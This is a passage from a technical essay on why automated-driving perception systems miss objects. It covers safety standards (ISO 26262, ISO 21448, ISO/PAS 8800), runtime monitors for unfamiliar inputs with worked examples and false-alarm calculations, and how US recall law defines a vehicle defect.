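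Part of the change may also be due to chance. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different detectors. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) therefore train each version of a model several times before comparing its mistakes with those of another version.

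### What the two faults have in common

These perception defects and ordinary software faults both arise during development, and every car with the same software has them. A hardware fault such as a cracked solder joint may affect only one car.

Both defects also produce repeatable failures. The null pointer crashes the tracker whenever an object has no track. A detector with fixed parameters generally produces the same output for an identical image, although small rounding differences between processors can change the output if a score is very close to the threshold. On the road, consecutive frames are never quite identical, so the detector may find the lorry in one frame and miss it in the next.

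The detector's mistake is easier to reproduce than many bugs if the car has saved the image of the lorry, because an engineer can run that image through the detector again as often as necessary. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can reliably reproduce its activation and "elusive" if they can't. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex programs are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of inputs and internal state.

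Installing two copies of the same component helps with neither fault, because two identical trackers crash on the same object and two identical detectors miss the same lorry. Avižienis and colleagues recommend identical copies for physical faults, which tend to occur independently, and separately designed versions for solid development faults.

Separate designs help less if their training data have the same gap. If two detectors each miss 1% of vehicles and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same vehicle in 0.01% of cases. If one vehicle in 10,000 is in an unfamiliar position and both detectors always miss it, the rate of shared misses roughly doubles, to 0.02%. Avižienis and colleagues warn that even independent faults, "especially omissions", can lead to similar errors.

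### Bugs in the code around the model

A detector can also perform badly because of a mistake in the program that trains or runs it. In *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) trace faults to the program's code, the software framework and the training data.

In one example, a developer on Stack Overflow complained of "bad performance" from a program that sorted inputs into several classes. The loss function was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the framework also computed accuracy class by class. If there are ten classes and the model confidently picks the wrong one, it is wrong about two classes, the one it picked and the true one, and right about the other eight. The reported accuracy is then 80% for a completely wrong answer. The developer could correct this by changing the loss function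 and the accuracy metric, without collecting new data.

Bugs of this sort can be hard to notice. Nakajima inserted a bug into a program that learns to recognise handwritten digits and compared it with a version that was probably correct. When trained on the same 60,000 images, the two had almost the same accuracy curves, so an ordinary test score did not reveal the bug. Nakajima then used each trained model to produce distorted copies of the training images and trained again on those copies. Accuracy on the normal test images fell by about 0.4 with the faulty program and by about 0.1 with the other version.

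Engineers can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. If the detector finds overturned lorries after they correct the loss function and retrain on the same images, the code was at fault. If it finds them after they leave the code alone and add images of overturned lorries, missing data is the more likely cause. Symptoms during training are a less reliable guide. Hashemifar and colleagues list eight, including neurons that stop responding and gradients that grow without limit. Most of these point to settings such as the learning rate, but "improper training data" is also a possible cause when accuracy fails to improve.

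A mistake in the code that runs the detector can give it images unlike any in training, even on an ordinary street. For example, the code might swap the red and blue values of every pixel. Like the blurred images from a loose camera, these images are not in-ODD OOD inputs, and collecting more images of the street would not fix the mistake.

*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) examined 386 reported issues from 40 open-source systems. Nearly half of the genuine bugs affected machine-learning components, and these were more complex to fix than the others, as measured by commits, changed files and changed lines. But the study covers bugs in program code, so it doesn't show how much work it takes to fill a gap in the training data.

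### Is a misclassification a bug?

Many software engineers would hesitate to call the missed lorry a bug. In ordinary software, they take a difference between expected and actual output as evidence of a fault. Hashemifar and colleagues say this inference does not carry over to neural networks, because no model is guaranteed to classify every input correctly. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh likewise say a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a fault.

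It is reasonable not to file a bug report for each isolated mistake. A model that is right 97% of the time gets about 300 of 10,000 images wrong. Filing 300 reports would be pointless if nobody could say what to change, and a retrained model would make a somewhat different set of mistakes.

The literature isn't entirely consistent. The 2023 study of open-source systems, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, describes the malfunction of learned functions on unseen data as a new type of bug. It defines a machine-learning bug as a difference between existing and required behaviour. The two statements are compatible if the requirement applies to a large set of inputs rather than to each input, but engineers then have to decide which sets to consider.

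A cluster of failures with a single cause is a different matter from scattered mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all lorries and testers try it on ten overturned ones, of which it misses six. If being overturned made no difference and the misses were independent, the chance of missing six or more would be

Σ (10 choose k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000028,

where k runs from 6 to 10. That is about three in a million, so the fact that no model is perfect does not explain the result.

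Testers who sort the mistakes in enough different ways will always find some clusters by chance. If they try 1,000 groupings, they should expect about ten results with a one-in-a-hundred probability, but only about 0.003 results as unlikely as the lorry result. Testers also can't tell from a cluster alone what caused it. Perhaps most of the overturned lorries were photographed at night, and darkness was the real problem. To check whether missing data is the cause, the testers still need to retrain the model with added images, as in the comparison of weather conditions.

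If the evidence passes these tests, there is something specific to repair, and calling it a bug or defect seems fair. The word "necessarily" in the 2024 paper allows for this. A missed lorry alone is only a reason to investigate.

### How the standards divide the cases

Carmakers had a practical reason to separate malfunctions from limits of performance, because the first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) expressly excluded the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. If adaptive cruise control worked as designed but the design could not recognise a motorcycle, the standard did not cover the problem.

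The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO divides the sources of risk into random hardware failures, such as a camera chip burning out, and systematic failures, such as a null pointer, which results from a design mistake rather than wear. The standard assigns safety requirements a level from A to D, with D the most stringent, and the level determines which measures engineers must apply.

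ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are either an inadequate specification of what the vehicle should do, or an inadequate specification or performance of the electronic parts that do it. The standard applies where safety depends on perceiving the surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, and it excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. A functional insufficiency produces hazardous behaviour when the vehicle encounters a triggering condition, such as a lorry lying on its side.

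The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: a lorry driving normally | Area 2: an overturned lorry, after testers discover the problem |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd vehicle that nobody has tested but the detector would find | Area 3: an overturned lorry, before anyone discovers the problem |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 acceptably small. When a closed-track test reveals that the detector misses overturned lorries, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1. Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, so engineers have to estimate the remaining risk from driving and testing that could reveal new ones. The scheme therefore gives engineers a reason to keep looking for failures after they have repaired all the known ones.

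ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers both kinds of problem in components that use AI. According to ISO, it addresses undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance without sensing the road.

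By the wording of the three documents, the examples so far would divide roughly like this:

| Problem | Type | Main guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A camera chip burns out | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| The tracker uses a null pointer | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| Developers train a detector with the wrong loss function | Systematic error in an AI element | ISO/PAS 8800, adapting ISO 26262 |
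| A detector misses an overturned lorry because of missing images | Functional insufficiency | ISO/PAS 8800, extending ISO 21448 |

The boundary between the last two rows is less clear than it appears in the table. ISO 26262 defines calibration data as values that engineers load into software as parameters after building it, and gives an engine's idle speed as one example. The parameters of a trained detector arguably fit this definition, so one could treat unsuitable parameters as a systematic fault, like a wrong idle speed. However, an engineer can say what the idle speed should be, but has no list of correct values for a detector's millions of parameters and can only judge how well they work together.

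ISO has marked the ISO 26262 vocabulary as due for revision since July 2024, and its catalogue also lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so the wording of this boundary may change.

### The missing animal class

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, gives an example of how ISO/PAS 8800 treats missing data. In this example, an inadequate specification leads to a training dataset that lacks a certain class of animal. When the car later encounters such an animal, the model fails to detect it or misclassifies it.

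With a deer as the animal, the example unfolds as follows:

| Step | What happens | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The data specification does not ask for images of deer | Specification insufficiency |
| 2 | Developers follow it and collect none | Incomplete training dataset |
| 3 | The trained detector cannot reliably recognise deer | Insufficiency of the model, not yet visible |
| 4 | A deer stands on the road | Triggering condition |
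| 5 | The detector reports nothing, or the wrong class | Wrong output |
| 6 | The car does not brake in time | Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle |

Steps 1 to 3 correspond to a dormant fault in the older vocabulary. The deer is the activation pattern, the wrong output is the detector's failure, and the last step is the car's failure. The order of events is nearly the same in both vocabularies, but ISO 21448 adds that the fault need not be a malfunction, since the detector at step 5 does what its training led it to do.

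The label at step 1 depends on how the gap arose. Suppose the specification did ask for deer, but the team found only a few usable images, a difficulty described by a practitioner in Habibullah and colleagues' study. The specification would then be adequate, and the insufficiency would be in the detector's performance. The car would still hit the deer, but somebody would have to fix the data collection instead of the specification.

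The overturned lorry is harder to anticipate in a specification than the deer. A list of animals could include deer, but a specification that requires 10,000 lorries looks complete unless someone thinks to ask about their positions.

A wrong class at step 5 may also do no harm. If the detector labels the deer "cyclist", the car may still brake. UL Solutions accordingly says the animal "may reveal" the insufficiency and describes the collision as potential.

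### The dispute over "defect"

The main argument for calling such gaps defects is that the word keeps responsibility with the developer. People decided which images to collect, when to stop collecting, what the ODD should include and when to release the car. "Corner case" suggests instead that the car met an unreasonable situation, and "insufficiency" can sound like a natural limit of the technology.

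In their older vocabulary, Avižienis and colleagues include faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice, generally as trade-offs and sometimes for economic reasons. They observe that people often recognise these as faults only after a failure. Deciding to release a detector without collecting recordings from another winter fits this description well. They also allow "defect" as a name for a particular class of fault, so the term is compatible with their scheme.

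One objection to calling these failures defects is that ISO deliberately separated malfunctions from functional insufficiencies because they need different work. Engineers investigate a malfunction by looking for the point where a component departs from its design. A component with a functional insufficiency may work as designed, so they have to look for situations the design does not handle. If a team records a failure to detect an overturned lorry as a defect, adds 500 images and closes the report, it may never ask which other vehicles lie outside the training data.

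The word "defect" may also suggest that a product can be free of defects. A programmer can remove every unchecked pointer from a program and confirm this with a tool, but no team can make a detector recognize every unfamiliar object on public roads, or confirm that it does. If every missed object is a defect, every detector is defective, and the word no longer distinguishes carelessly built products from carefully built ones.

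ISO 21448 requires the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, including risk from scenarios that nobody has identified yet. This weakens the argument from responsibility, because a manufacturer cannot answer a complaint about overturned lorries by pointing out that the detector did not malfunction.

The objection to "defect" is also weaker if engineers use the word only for an identified cluster of failures with a known gap in the data. Used this way, the word is useful to testers and need not replace the terms that ISO uses to organise safety work. For a single missed object of unknown cause, "failure" is accurate and doesn't prejudge the explanation. Neither word determines whether a regulator can demand a recall, because the law has its own tests for a "defect". SAE J3016's term "system failure" doesn't settle the engineering question either, because it is unclear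 whether it covers a detector that works as built.

### Gaps that remain

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) examines whether nine standards and related texts address five weaknesses of neural networks. Six of the nine, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, address poor generalisation, the weakness closest to missing training data. ISO 26262 addresses none of the five. The paper concludes that the existing texts do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

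The comparison is fairly rough. It marks each weakness as covered or not without quoting the clauses. It dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, and its table leaves explainability blank for that document, although according to the text the document addresses it. A standard marked as covering generalisation also may not specify how many examples of a rare object, such as an overturned lorry, a dataset should contain.

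A more concrete gap in the same paper concerns attackers. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the risk from unseen objects as high, and one of their threat scenarios is a person deliberately placing such an object in front of a car. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, has no mark for generalisation in their comparison. The detector would receive the same image whether a strange object fell off a trailer or an attacker placed it on the road, but different teams might analyse the two cases under different standards, or each team might assume that the other had done the analysis.

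Pavlitska and colleagues propose analysing hazards and threats together. For the hazards, they apply the risk assessment of ISO 26262 to weaknesses such as poor generalisation, so they treat a functional insufficiency much like a malfunction. This may be practical, but it crosses the boundary ISO drew between the two standards.

The tests in Hawkins's stop-sign example, published in January 2025, have another gap. They are sensible, but they all start from conditions that somebody has named. The people who verify the detector work independently of its developers. They add images at the extremes of the listed conditions and combinations that experts consider difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The selected model achieves the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. The example is not presented as covering every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so it would be unfair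 to blame the whole document for this gap.

Researchers often test fault-finding tools on "mutants", models they have deliberately damaged, because real faults are difficult to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 3.48% of the GitHub issues and 2.93% of the Stack Overflow posts about deep-learning faults were reproducible. They found that mutants made by changing the data or program before training behaved more like real faults than mutants made by changing a trained model directly.

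That result gives some support to testing for data gaps by removing images and retraining. However, the tools that damage models before training generally introduce one change at a time, while real faults often combine problems in the data, the network design and the training settings. The real faults in the study also came from general collections of machine-learning bugs, not from driving systems. Removing every overturned lorry from a dataset may imitate a real gap well, but the study doesn't show this.

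There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. ISO/PAS 8800 states that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk. Each manufacturer therefore has to make its own assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Two manufacturers with the same ODD could test their systems on different numbers of overturned lorries, or on none, and both could argue that they had followed the document.

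## Recognising such inputs on the road

Some gaps in the training data will remain when the cars start driving, so developers add runtime monitors like the one in the stop-sign study. A monitor's warnings are useful only if they come in time and false warnings are rare.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three kinds, which answer different questions:

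- An ODD monitor answers "Are we inside the ODD?" It compares measurements such as position and rainfall with the listed conditions.
- An OOD monitor answers "Does this input resemble the training data?" It examines the input without using the model it protects.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor answers "Is this output likely to be wrong?" It examines the model's internal features or its outputs.

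Suppose a car with the sample ODD from earlier meets the pedestrian in the carnival costume on a dry afternoon, and the detector outputs no box.

The ODD monitor detects that the car is inside the geofence, in daylight, without rain, and travelling at a permitted speed. It correctly raises no alarm, and better sensors would only confirm that the car is inside its ODD.

The OOD monitor might raise an alarm, depending on what it measures. Dario and colleagues built a simple one that computes four properties of the whole image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. It rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. A person who fills 60 by 150 pixels takes up about 1% of a 1280 by 720 image, so the costume would hardly change any of the four. A monitor that compares the content of images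 has a better chance of detecting it.

The OMS monitor that Dario and colleagues built checks the features belonging to each box in the detector's output, so it has nothing to check here because there is no box. Other OMS monitors use the detector's internal activations to judge the whole image, so they could still raise an alarm. But if the detector responds to the costume as it does to an empty street, those activations will look normal.

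### The Mahalanobis distance

Many monitors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. One widely used measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual version for a network that classifies images:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features φ(x), the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores.
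2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c of its features.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how widely the features spread around their class means, and in which directions.
4. For a new image x, compute its distance to each class,

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and keep the smallest. (Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance.)

5. Reject the image if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

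This amounts to fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) to each class and rejecting images that lie far from the centre of every one.

Real networks have hundreds of features or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose four training images of pedestrians have the features (0, 3), (4, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 4), and four of cars have (8, 3), (12, 3), (10, 2) and (10, 4). The class means are (2, 3) and (10, 3). Around these means, the average squared deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, and the two do not vary together. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are a new image's deviations from a class mean, the formula becomes

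d = Δ₁²/2 + Δ₂²/0.5.

If the features really follow these Gaussians, 95% of familiar images lie within a distance of about 6 of their own class mean.

| New image | Features | Distance to pedestrians | Distance to cars | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 3) | 4.5 | 12.5 | Accepted |
| B | (2, 6) | 18 | 50 | Rejected |
| C | (9, 3) | 24.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |

Images A and B are both three units from the pedestrian mean by ordinary distance. The monitor rejects only B, because pedestrians in the training data vary a lot in the first feature and little in the second.

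Image C shows how the method can fail. If C is the costumed pedestrian, the network has placed its features among those of cars, and the monitor accepts it as a very typical car. The method does not prevent this because it relies on the network's features, and training did not require the network to preserve whatever makes a costume unusual.

The Gaussian assumption can also be wrong. Müller and Hein compared monitors on two image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. The first classifier labelled 87.1% of ordinary test images correctly, but its monitor accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images. The second was slightly less accurate, at 84.5%, but its monitor accepted only 31.3%. In the first network, the length of the feature vector varied far more than a Gaussian distribution allows, and images with short vectors passed as familiar regardless of their content.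 Even plain black images often pass this kind of monitor. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length made the method more reliable across 44 networks.

Most researchers call this an OOD detector, but Dario and colleagues class it as an OMS monitor because it uses the model's features. An alarm could therefore mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the model has made an error on a familiar one.

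### Lower risk for fewer pixels

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so a monitor can check its output even where a box detector would report nothing. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied the Mahalanobis distance to single pixels in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets, and fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class, using up to a million correctly classified pixels. The features were the network's 19 class scores.

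They define risk as 1 − IoU, where IoU is the overlap score for segmentation, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels for which the system still gives an answer. A stricter threshold should lower both. Their example safety requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table gives the coverage at 15% risk, in per cent.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+ (MobileNet) | DeepLabv3+ (ResNet) |
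| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes, validation set | 99.19 | 98.18 | 98.67 |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.19 | 46.36 | 93.48 |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 42.66 |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

On new images from Cityscapes, the networks started with a risk of 18% to 20% and reached 15% by giving up less than 2% of the pixels. To reach 15% on BDD100K, they had to give up more than 99%, which leaves a car with practically no view of the road. Accepting a higher risk means giving up fewer pixels. On BDD100K, the best network could lower its risk from about 43% to 28.59% by giving up half of them.

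Some of the loss comes from differences in cameras, viewing angles and class definitions rather than from unfamiliar streets; A2D2 splits some classes more finely than Cityscapes. However, the figures show the method at its best, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, which a moving car could not do. For PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk, because it removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

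### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues apply their idea of model scope to monitors, and argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects. To show how much the choice of criterion matters, they simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it on two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Nine sets showed new kinds of object, nine had altered brightness or sharpness, and nine contained adversarial attacks.

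Even with new kinds of object, which the classifier can't get right, the perfect monitor typically missed more than 7% of all the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. With the other two types, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The brightness figures quoted earlier give a rough estimate of how many errors an OOD monitor could catch. The network makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images (93.7% right) and 4,480 on 10,000 images brightened by a factor of 3 (55.2% right). A perfect monitor would reject all the bright images and so catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but more than half of the answers it rejected would be correct.

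On the road, unfamiliar inputs are much rarer than that. If only 100 of 10,000 images are bright, the network makes about 624 errors on the other 9,900 and 45 on the bright ones. The same perfect monitor then catches less than 7% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or wrong predictions, so a good score on detecting unfamiliar images is a poor reason to choose a monitor for a car. They also found that leaving out the training images the network gets wrong helps when fitting a monitor. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%.

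These experiments used small pictures of objects and house numbers, so the percentages don't apply to driving, although the argument does.

### A test on aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a landing cone, which allows, for example, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. The OOD monitor used the four image properties described above. The OMS monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values for correct detections and rejected values outside it.

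An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last is calculated from those three.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
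| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected almost a third of all images even though the network had them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other but that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

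The results in the last column are less favourable. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be correct. The ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than that, and only the OMS monitor was much good at finding errors. The ODD monitor, however, is designed to keep the aircraft within its permitted conditions rather than to find errors.

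In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, frosted blur, fog or noise to the test images, at three strengths each. The aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes. The OOD monitor now caught far more errors than the OMS monitor. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of them. In medium fog, the OOD monitor caught about three quarters of the errors but also rejected correct outputs on 58.7% of all images. But with medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the OOD monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images.

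As in the landing tests, an ODD monitor on a car would raise no alarm, at least for changes that the car's other sensors don't measure. False alarms are also a problem in driving. The OOD monitor's good results apply less well to driving, because fog and noise change the whole image, whereas a costume or an overturned lorry may change only a small part of it. Unlike a driving system, a landing system could also treat an empty output as a sign of failure, because every test image contained exactly one runway.

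### Recent results from driving data

Newer methods are much better at recognising unfamiliar driving images. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) computed features with large networks already trained on broad collections of images, then modelled the distribution of those features across Cityscapes images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Their best monitor accepted 16% of images from Lost and Found, a dataset of real hazards on the road, while an older method that compares an image's features with its nearest neighbours accepted 78%. Real rain was harder to detect, and about 35% of those images passed as familiar.

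Recognising unfamiliar images was less useful for avoiding errors. Keser and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and ran it on images from India, nearly all of which their monitor could tell apart from Cityscapes. The network's mIoU was 43.58% on all the Indian images and 49.38% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. This is a real gain, but it required discarding three quarters of the images, and the score was still poor. The result fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues.

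Two studies from 2026 predict missed objects directly. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a monitor on the internal features of camera detectors. The monitor scored a frame with a missed object higher than a frame without one 72% to 91% of the time, depending on the detector and the dataset. Guessing would achieve 50%.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies a similar method to a lidar detector, using activations from four successive frames. In 918 of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres in the corridor ahead. When set to catch 95% of these frames, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the others. It therefore raised about 872 correct alarms and 3,872 false ones, so 18% of alarms were correct, compared with 15% for a monitor that flags frames at random. When set to catch only half of the frames with misses, it still flagged 23.9%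 of the others. Using a single frame gave slightly worse results. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than guessing, probably because frames with many objects contain both more misses and more confident detections.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, studied monitoring inside an ODD. Their example ODD for BDD100K includes clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather, on city streets and highways, by day and night. It excludes two combinations of conditions in which their detector was unreliable. Within this ODD, two standard classifiers did about as well as a random monitor at finding frames with missed objects.

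Salvi and colleagues also counted only the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, which affected roughly half a per cent of frames. A neural network caught most of these but raised false alarms on 77% of all frames. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules, raised false alarms on only 3.2%, but by their table it caught none of the dangerous misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done as well. They nevertheless present it as protection with few false alarms. Caught and uncaught errors in the table should add up to the same total for every monitor, but for missed objects in general the total varies from 40% to 47% of frames.

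### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is an OOD input inside the ODD. A monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a million scenes there are 100 such inputs, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900 scenes, or 49,995. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2%.

The false-alarm rate of 5% is the usual one in benchmarks, where researchers usually set the monitor to accept 95% of familiar images. If the car assessed one scene per second, it would have a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about one ordinary scene in 10,500.

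Some of these alarms may be useful by accident, because the detector can also be wrong about a familiar scene. Some of the 95 correct alarms are unnecessary, because the detector may find the strange object anyway. The 0.2% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, not how often an alarm prevents a crash.

Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because those frames are nearly identical. A reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next two. If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, the monitor would still catch 0.95³, or 86%, of the unfamiliar scenes, and about 41% of alarms would be correct. Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second, and a car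 at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off explicitly. The method compares the paths a car predicted for other road users with the paths they then took, to detect when the prediction errors start to follow a different distribution. It is judged by the delay before an alarm and the average time between false alarms. It can't help with the costumed pedestrian, because without a detection there is no predicted path to compare.

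Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore unfamiliar things that don't matter. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should use all of the robot's sensors to monitor whether the whole decision-making system is about to perform badly. An inflatable dinosaur in a front garden may be very unlike the training data, but the car can drive past it safely.

### After an alarm

Hodge and colleagues point out that developers need to plan the response to an alarm in advance, including what the system does immediately and how engineers later deal with the cause. The immediate options differ a good deal in cost:

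- The car can rely more on another sensor, such as a radar, if that sensor covers the same area.
- It can slow down and keep a larger distance.
- It can ask a person on board or a remote operator for help.
- It can stop, which at Level 4 is the fallback described in J3016.

Slowing down is often the most sensible response to a weak alarm. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the risk, and that the car should proceed with caution. With firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 from 30 km/h. Slowing down also gives the detector more images of the unfamiliar object before the car reaches it, and a pedestrian more time to get out of the way.

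A monitor that judges whole frames, like the one by Yatbaz and colleagues, doesn't show where the missed object is, so the planner can't steer around it. A map of unreliable pixels is more helpful because the planner can at least treat a doubtful patch of road as occupied.

If a person needs five seconds to understand the situation before taking over, a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time, which is too far if a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. Salvi and colleagues warn that false alarms would lead to frequent take-over requests, and people may stop taking them seriously.

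A car that brakes without a visible reason may be hit from behind, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. In the calculation above, the monitor raises about 527 alarms for every correct one. Stopping at every alarm would reduce harm overall only if the one justified stop prevented more harm, on average, than all 527 stops caused. This might be true of slowing down slightly, but it is hard to believe of emergency stops on a motorway. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car then has to check that the hard shoulder is clear, and that check may rely on the same detector that caused the alarm.

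## Failures on public roads and the legal meaning of defect

When a car hits something that its software misjudged, engineers look for the cause, because missing training images and missing code need different repairs. Regulators ask whether the risk is unreasonable and whether the manufacturer has to remove it. In a damages case, a court decides who pays. A failure can therefore count as a legal defect before anyone knows what kind of engineering defect it is.

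### Failures in normal operation

The main US statute is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30102. Definitions*, "defect" covers "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. This definition is circular, so the courts had to supply a test. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle or component is defective when it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation".

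The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, explained in a guidance bulletin how this test applies to automated driving. The bulletin has no legal force, but it sets out how the agency interprets its own powers. According to NHTSA (2016), a "significant" number of failures need only be more than trivial. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, how much the component matters for safe operation, and how severe the harm is. The record of failures can be enough to establish a defect, even if nobody knows why the component fails.

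If engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers the hazard a defect even if no vehicle has failed yet. For example, if a manufacturer's test team finds that its detector misses overturned lorries because the training images lack them, NHTSA would consider the cars defective before any of them hits a lorry. Read strictly, this view would make every weakness that testers can explain a defect, and defect-based testing is designed to find such weaknesses.

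For a recall, the defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death. This requirement concerns future risk, and the threshold can be low. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable. In another case that year, the court treated a defect that is systematic and prevalent in a class of vehicles as an unreasonable risk on its face. A gap in training data easily counts as systematic, since it affects every car that runs the same perception model. But NHTSA accepts that manufacturers need not build vehicles that "never fail", so an occasional missed object is not automatically grounds for a recall.

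NHTSA treats software, including the code and data "used to operate computers", as vehicle equipment. The parameters of a trained detector fit this description. The training images probably don't, because they stay with the developer and no car uses them to drive. This makes little practical difference, since a gap in the images affects the parameters, which the car does use.

The court's test covers failures during "specified use", and an ODD is the manufacturer's own specification of where its system should drive. A failure inside the ODD is therefore a clear case of failure in "normal operation". This conclusion is an inference, because NHTSA's bulletin does not mention ODDs.

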